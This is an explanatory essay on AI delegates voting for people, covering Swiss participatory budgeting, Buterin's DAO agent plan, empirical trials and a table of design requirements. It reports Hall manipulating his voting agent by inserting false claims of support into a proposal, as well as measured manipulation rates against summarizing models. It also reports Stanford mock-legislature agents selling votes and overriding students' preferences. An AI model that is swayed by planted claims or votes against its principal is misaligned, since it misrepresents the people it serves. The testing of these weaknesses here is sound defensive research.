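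The models predicted individual ballots in Aarau poorly. On Majumdar and colleagues' measure, which compares projects in pairs, the models' choices matched people's by only 5.7%, compared with 84.5% in US presidential elections with two options. But under two proportional rules, including equal shares, the winning projects matched by an average of 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the popularity rule. Part of that advantage arose because equal shares picks more winners, but the proportional rules still did 22.8% better when the number of winners was held equal.

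Majumdar and colleagues explain that inexpensive projects need few supporters, so they tend to win even if some votes change. That helps when a city funds many projects, but not with a single yes-or-no question about a playground. The models were older, and current models might predict individual ballots better.

The researchers also asked whether AI could represent people who don't vote. They used survey answers to identify voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed those voters' ballots and substituted AI-generated ones. When models represented 94 of 126 voters with little political interest, the outcome recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than when models represented randomly chosen voters. Recovery was also about 7.5% higher on average under the proportional rules.

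These "abstainers" had actually voted, which is how the researchers knew what the outcome should have been. People who really stay at home may differ from them. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing abstainers with AI, and that representing someone who abstained deliberately might not be desirable. A more basic objection is that an abstainer has given nobody permission to vote for them. A city could offer AI delegates to people who find voting difficult, but it couldn't legitimately assign one to everyone who stayed at home, even if the predicted ballots were accurate.

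### Counting weight by model

An organization that accepts votes from AI delegates should count voting weight by underlying model as well as by named delegate. Suppose the town receives 10,000 ballots on the playground. Residents cast 4,000 themselves, and 6,000 AI delegates cast one each. If 4,500 of those delegates run on the same model, a count by named delegate would show no one with more than one vote and miss that 4,500 votes came from a single model.

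The count should include only votes that a model inferred. If Ana tells her delegate to vote yes, the model passes on her decision, so her vote doesn't add to the model's influence. Each ballot therefore needs a record of which model handled it and whether the principal stated the vote or the model inferred it. To protect the secret ballot, the town can publish totals without revealing who used which model.

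How large a share is too large depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a model casts a share *m* of all ballots, its users are typical of the town, and everyone else's vote is recorded correctly. Its errors reverse a majority in favor if

*m* × (*s* × *a* − (1 − *s*) × *b*) > *s* − 1/2.

The left side is the support that the model's errors remove, and the right side is the amount by which true support exceeds half. With the earlier error rates of 26% for supporters and 20% for opponents, the result reverses at these shares:

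| True support for the playground | Support lost if the model cast every ballot | Share of ballots at which the result reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3.5 points | 29% |
| 52% | 3.9 points | 51% |
| 55% | 5.3 points | 94% |

With 45% of the ballots, the model in the example could reverse the result if true support were 51% but not if it were 52%. A fixed limit would be too strict for most votes and too loose for the closest ones. A better rule would work like an automatic recount. Before the count, the town would ask a random sample of the model's users how they want to vote and compare their answers with the votes it inferred. If the model's errors could account for the winning margin, the town would ask all the model's users to confirm their votes before declaring a result.

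Asking people to confirm is fairer than discarding votes above a cap, since Ana shouldn't lose her vote because her neighbors chose the same software. It also gives companies less reason to evade the count, although some still might. A company could sell one model under several names, or its agent could tell people how to vote and let them submit the ballots themselves. People could already copy a proxy's ballot, but software can advise thousands of them at once. The town can reduce the renaming problem by requiring companies to disclose which model they use, but it can't prevent people from following advice.

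Separate totals can still understate the combined weight of models that make the same mistakes. If tests show that two companies' models usually err in the same direction on ballots like this one, the town should combine their totals when it checks the margin.

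## Judging a delegate: a personal voting agent examined

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed that members of online organizations let personal AI delegates vote for them. His plan is only a sketch, but researchers have tried out similar agents, and their results help show whether such a delegate could legitimately act on what it infers.

### What Buterin proposes

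The organizations are DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations). Their members vote on matters such as grants and software upgrades, and programs on a blockchain carry out the results. A member's voting power usually depends on how many of the organization's tokens they own.

Suppose Mira owns tokens in a DAO that funds open-source software. Under Buterin's plan, a language model would infer her preferences from her writing and conversations and vote on her behalf, asking her when it was unsure about something important. Rodrigues (2026) reports that the agents would automate routine participation, which can involve thousands of decisions, and flag only critical issues for human review. Buterin also suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to reward good proposals and filter out spam.

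He wants to keep votes secret so that nobody can bribe or coerce Mira. Some decisions, such as a DAO's hiring, also depend on confidential information. For these, Mira's model would examine the information inside a secure computing environment and output only a judgment, according to Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance*. Neither Mira nor anyone else would see the information.

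Buterin doesn't want an AI to run the organization, an idea he calls dystopian. NEAR, another blockchain project, has explored both an AI leader and AI delegates. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025) announced an "AI President" that would govern NEAR so that people could "focus on other things". NEAR is also building AI delegates for DAO votes, according to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. In *Stanford OpenLab x House of Stake*, NEAR's governance program, House of Stake, announces a partnership to test AI agents under human oversight.

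### The case for voting agents

The best argument for Buterin's plan is that DAOs work badly without it. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout is often well below 10% and that a few large token holders dominate the results. Many members who don't vote hand their votes to those same holders. So instead of comparing an imperfect agent with thousands of members who study every proposal, we should compare it with the realistic alternative, a DAO in which a handful of people decide.

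Shareholders are in a similar position. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have over 90% of the market for advising investment funds on how to vote. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that when the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a voting policy for their shares, only 2% of those eligible signed up. The researchers propose an AI representative that would learn each investor's stated preferences and vote accordingly, but they have not yet tested one.

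Even rather inaccurate agents can reflect members' preferences better than a vote with low turnout. Suppose a DAO has 10,000 members with one token each, and 55% of them oppose a risky investment. Only 800 vote, 60% of them in favor, so the investment goes ahead. Now suppose every member has an agent, and the agents misread 30% of the members on each side. They record 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52% of members as opposed, and the investment fails, as most members wanted.

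This depends on the errors being balanced, because uneven errors can reverse a majority, as in the playground example. It also depends on members holding equal numbers of tokens. If five people own 60% of the tokens, they can outvote everyone else even at full turnout. Personal agents can help members take back votes they have handed to powerful proxies, but they can't change who owns the tokens.

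Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object to the whole approach in *Position*, arguing that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them". They think much of the value of democratic discussion comes from people justifying their views to one another and sometimes changing their minds, which an agent can't do for them. That is a good reason for Mira to decide the most important questions herself. It is a weaker reason for her to decide on the hundredth small grant of the year, which she wouldn't have discussed with anyone.

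### How well agents represent people

Capponi and colleagues compared one AI voter's votes with the results of 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs and found strong agreement. But an agent that agrees with the winning side may only be reproducing the preferences of the large holders who decided the vote. To judge a personal agent, we need to compare its votes with those of the person it represents.

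In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people. In an online experiment, 267 Brazilians made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half of the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices. Their reported accuracy was about 70–77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

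The models used more than party loyalty to predict people's choices. They usually did better than a rule that assumed people always choose their own side's policies, and they could often predict choices between two policies from the same candidate. But all six were more accurate for liberals than for other participants, and for people with a college education than for those without one. The models' answers also sometimes changed when the order of the two policies was reversed.

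We can't judge how accurate Mira's agent would be from these figures. They come from old models that predicted strangers' choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. Buterin's agents would learn from a person's own words, which might make them considerably more accurate.

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class that tried something closer to that. About 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, then trained agents by talking to them about their own views. The agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time. They ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might have done better.

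Two agents matched all ten votes. One student had told her agent to ask questions it expected her to find hard, and the other had told his to challenge his answers. Two successes in one class are weak evidence for either method, but both students gave their agents information they might never otherwise have written down. An agent that only reads what Mira has already written can't question her or challenge her answers.

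For the largest trial, described in *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join discussions on its own. At the time of the analysis, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they relied on stored information alone (0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed their users on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough because it includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that a model's own assumptions fill the gaps in its information about the user. The Cooperative AI Foundation's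 *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a similar tendency on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where bots left to themselves mostly reflect their training data.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Corrections generally carried over to later discussions but did not change the agent's past contributions.

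### What people tell their agents

An agent's accuracy also depends on how much its user chooses to reveal. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyze this choice with game theory. Let *θ* be what a person wants, *μ* what the model assumes about people in general, and *λ* a number from 0 to 1 that rises as the person reveals more. On average, the agent expresses the preference

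*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*.

Suppose Mira wants her DAO to spend $80,000 on a security audit, another member wants $70,000, and the model assumes $50,000. If *λ* is 0.6 for both members, their agents submit $68,000 and $62,000. The average is $65,000, whereas the members would have settled on $75,000 without agents. If the other member had wanted only $20,000, the agents would have submitted $68,000 and $32,000, and the average would have been $50,000, the same as without agents, because the two errors cancel out.

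Chen and colleagues prove that nobody reveals everything, because it takes too much effort. People who agree with each other reveal less than people who disagree, because each can rely on the other's agent to represent their shared preferences. The group never gets a result closer to its members' preferences than it would by voting directly, though it can still be better off with agents if voting directly takes enough effort.

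The model covers only two people and a decision that averages their wishes. It also compares agents with a vote in which everyone takes part, so it understates what agents could add to a DAO where more than 90% of members don't vote. But it shows that even with higher turnout, the result shifts toward whatever the AI model assumes if Mira and her allies all leave their agents poorly informed.

### Hall's test

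Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, built a personal voting agent and then tried to mislead it. He built it from Claude Opus 4.5 and a summary of his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He gave the agent a real shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given.

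Hall then added false claims to the proposal about who supported it, but left its request to Microsoft unchanged. The agent now recommended voting yes. Hall took about ten minutes to find a way to reverse the agent's vote.

Hall also built an agent that imitated ISS. It agreed with the firm's recommendations on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to its instructions noticeably changed that figure. The agent was harder to persuade than one without those instructions, though Hall still reversed one of its recommendations by reframing a proposal. A high match rate on ordinary proposals is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle text written to influence it.

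Hall's test demonstrates such manipulation but can't show how often it succeeds. Gudiño-Rosero provides more systematic evidence from a related task, in which a language model summarizes a group's opinions. When one contribution contained a manipulation, a small model without defenses misstated the group's position in 57.9% of cases. The best set of defenses reduced this to 20.2%, but also changed about 15% of summaries that nobody had tampered with. Manipulation worked best when opinion was evenly divided, which is also when a few wrong votes can change a result.

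In Free Systems, Hall recommends that organizations instruct their agents to consider what a proposal would do and to discount claims about who supports it. He would treat an agent as one adviser among several, not as an automated voter. He wants AI companies to strengthen their defenses, find better ways to learn users' preferences, offer models with different political outlooks, and warn users when a small change in wording would reverse a recommendation. He advises voters not to assume that an agent shares their values just because they told it to vote on their behalf.

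Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026) quotes him describing how he helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation and studied governance in crypto. These interests are relevant, but they don't obviously explain his result, since a crypto investor would presumably prefer to hear that voting agents work.

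### The proposal step by step

Buterin's plan fails the requirement that an inference hold in every relevant frame. The agent asks only when it is unsure, but a model can give opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, both with high confidence. Hall's agent gave opposite recommendations on the same request to Microsoft. Mira's own words also vary with the frame, since she may sound stricter about spending in a public forum than in a message to a friend. A builder could have the agent judge several rewordings of each proposal and ask Mira whenever its votes differ. That would catch many problems, though some manipulations would probably still work after the rewording.

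The plan doesn't say which of Mira's views the agent may correct. Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. This is attractive when Mira hasn't read the proposal, but it could let the agent change her standards as well as supply facts she missed. If she has written "never fund a project without an audit" and the agent discovers that a project has none, it can vote no because it is applying her standard. If it decides that a better-informed Mira would care less about audits, it is replacing her standard with its own. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing people such predictions to consider, which would leave the decision with her.

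Another open question is how the agent should combine different kinds of evidence. Most of Mira's writing isn't instructions. "We fund too much marketing", typed to a friend in March, is evidence about what she wants, while "vote against marketing grants" is an instruction. The agent should label the two differently and ask her when they conflict, but under Buterin's rule it would ask only if the conflict made it unsure about something important. A reader commented on Free Systems that people often don't express their preferences honestly, so an agent would have to separate their real views from attempts to fit in.

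An agent that reads Mira's conversations also builds up a detailed record of her politics. Gudiño-Rosero warns that such records could help someone monitor or manipulate people, and recommends that citizens keep control of the models and data that represent them.

The plan also leaves the endorsement requirement open, because it doesn't specify what the agent must be unsure about before it asks Mira. Asking when the agent is unsure and the issue is important resembles the rule that weighs the expected loss from acting against the burden of asking her. But if the agent considers only how Mira would vote, it may confidently act on a prejudice she is trying to overcome.

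Voting creates another difficulty, because a single vote rarely changes the result. Suppose a bad decision would cost each member $500, and Mira's vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding it. A wrong vote then costs her 50 cents on average. If her agent is 95% sure, voting without asking has an expected cost of 2.5 cents, less than the dollar she would pay to avoid a question. Every other member's agent makes the same calculation, so no member is asked. But agents that run on the same model may all be wrong together. A 5% chance of that has an expected cost of $25 per member, which justifies asking. The builder should therefore calculate the expected loss as if all similar agents would make the same mistake.

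The plan passes the test of authority, provided Mira deliberately switches the agent on and names the DAO in which it may vote. Her instruction then covers votes based on inferred preferences, but nothing else the agent might do with her votes. In a mock legislature at Stanford, the students' agents could sell their votes for tokens, and the students couldn't overrule them. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences. Mira's mandate should forbid selling votes and let her override any vote before it counts. It should also expire, since her values may change and, as Hall points out, people may not bother to retrain their agents.

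Buterin's plan also passes the test on delegation chains, because Mira's agent casts her vote without going through human proxies. Users could recreate the chains by telling their agents to copy someone else's agent, so the DAO should record such instructions as delegations. Secrecy makes the voting record harder to design, because Mira needs to see how her agent voted, but a record that proves it to her could also prove it to someone who is paying for her vote. When the agent judges confidential information, she can't check its reasons, so she should be able to exclude those decisions from its mandate.

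How to limit concentrated voting weight is still unresolved, because many members' agents may run on the same model. Hall imagines a future in which three systems control 80% of shareholder votes, and anyone who wants to win a vote studies those systems instead of persuading shareholders. A DAO could count inferred votes by model, but anonymous ballots make this harder. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin already wants to use, let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. In principle, they could show which model produced a ballot without revealing who cast it.

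Low turnout is a good reason to try such agents, but it doesn't justify relaxing these requirements, because a DAO can gain much of the benefit while meeting them. Mira's agent could vote on its own on small, reversible matters where she has set a clear standard. On larger matters, it could send her a recommendation with its reasons and abstain if she doesn't reply. Turnout on the biggest decisions would rise less than Buterin hopes, but members would have considered each additional vote.

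### The constraints in one table

Builders and auditors can apply the same tests to delegates that shop, book or pay.

| Requirement | Result it rests on | How to test it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unasked only if the inference holds in every relevant frame and under every reasonable assumption about mistakes | Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any set of wants can fit a person's behavior | Change the wording, order and timing while keeping the options the same | The delegate's choice changes |
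| Correct a choice only by a standard the principal set or an undisputed ranking | Infante and colleagues' argument that choices can vary with the frame without any error of reasoning | Look up the standard behind each correction | The only justification is what the principal "really" wants |
| Learn from both past choices and instructions, and ask when they conflict | Ellis and Huang's finding that predictions from the two sources differed in 25% of cases | Run the delegate on each source separately and compare the results | The delegate settles conflicts without telling the principal |
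| Ask unless the expected loss from an unendorsed act is smaller than the cost of the question | Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people use a product more while benefiting less | Have the principal review a random sample of acts | The principal regrets acts that the delegate predicted correctly |
| Use behavior to carry out a mandate, never to create or widen one | The rule in agency law that authority must come from what the principal has expressed to the agent | Remove the inferred preferences and check whether the instructions still cover that kind of act | Only the principal's past behavior supports the act |
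| Keep delegation chains short, recorded and open to interruption | The calculation that 74% agreement per handover falls to 55.5% after three | Cancel the permission partway and see whether the last agent stops | An agent acts on a canceled permission, or treats a guess as an instruction |
| Count inferred votes by underlying model | Kohli's estimate that nine models provided about 2.2 independent votes | Ask a random sample of each model's users how they would vote, and measure errors separately for each side | The model's errors could account for the winning margin |
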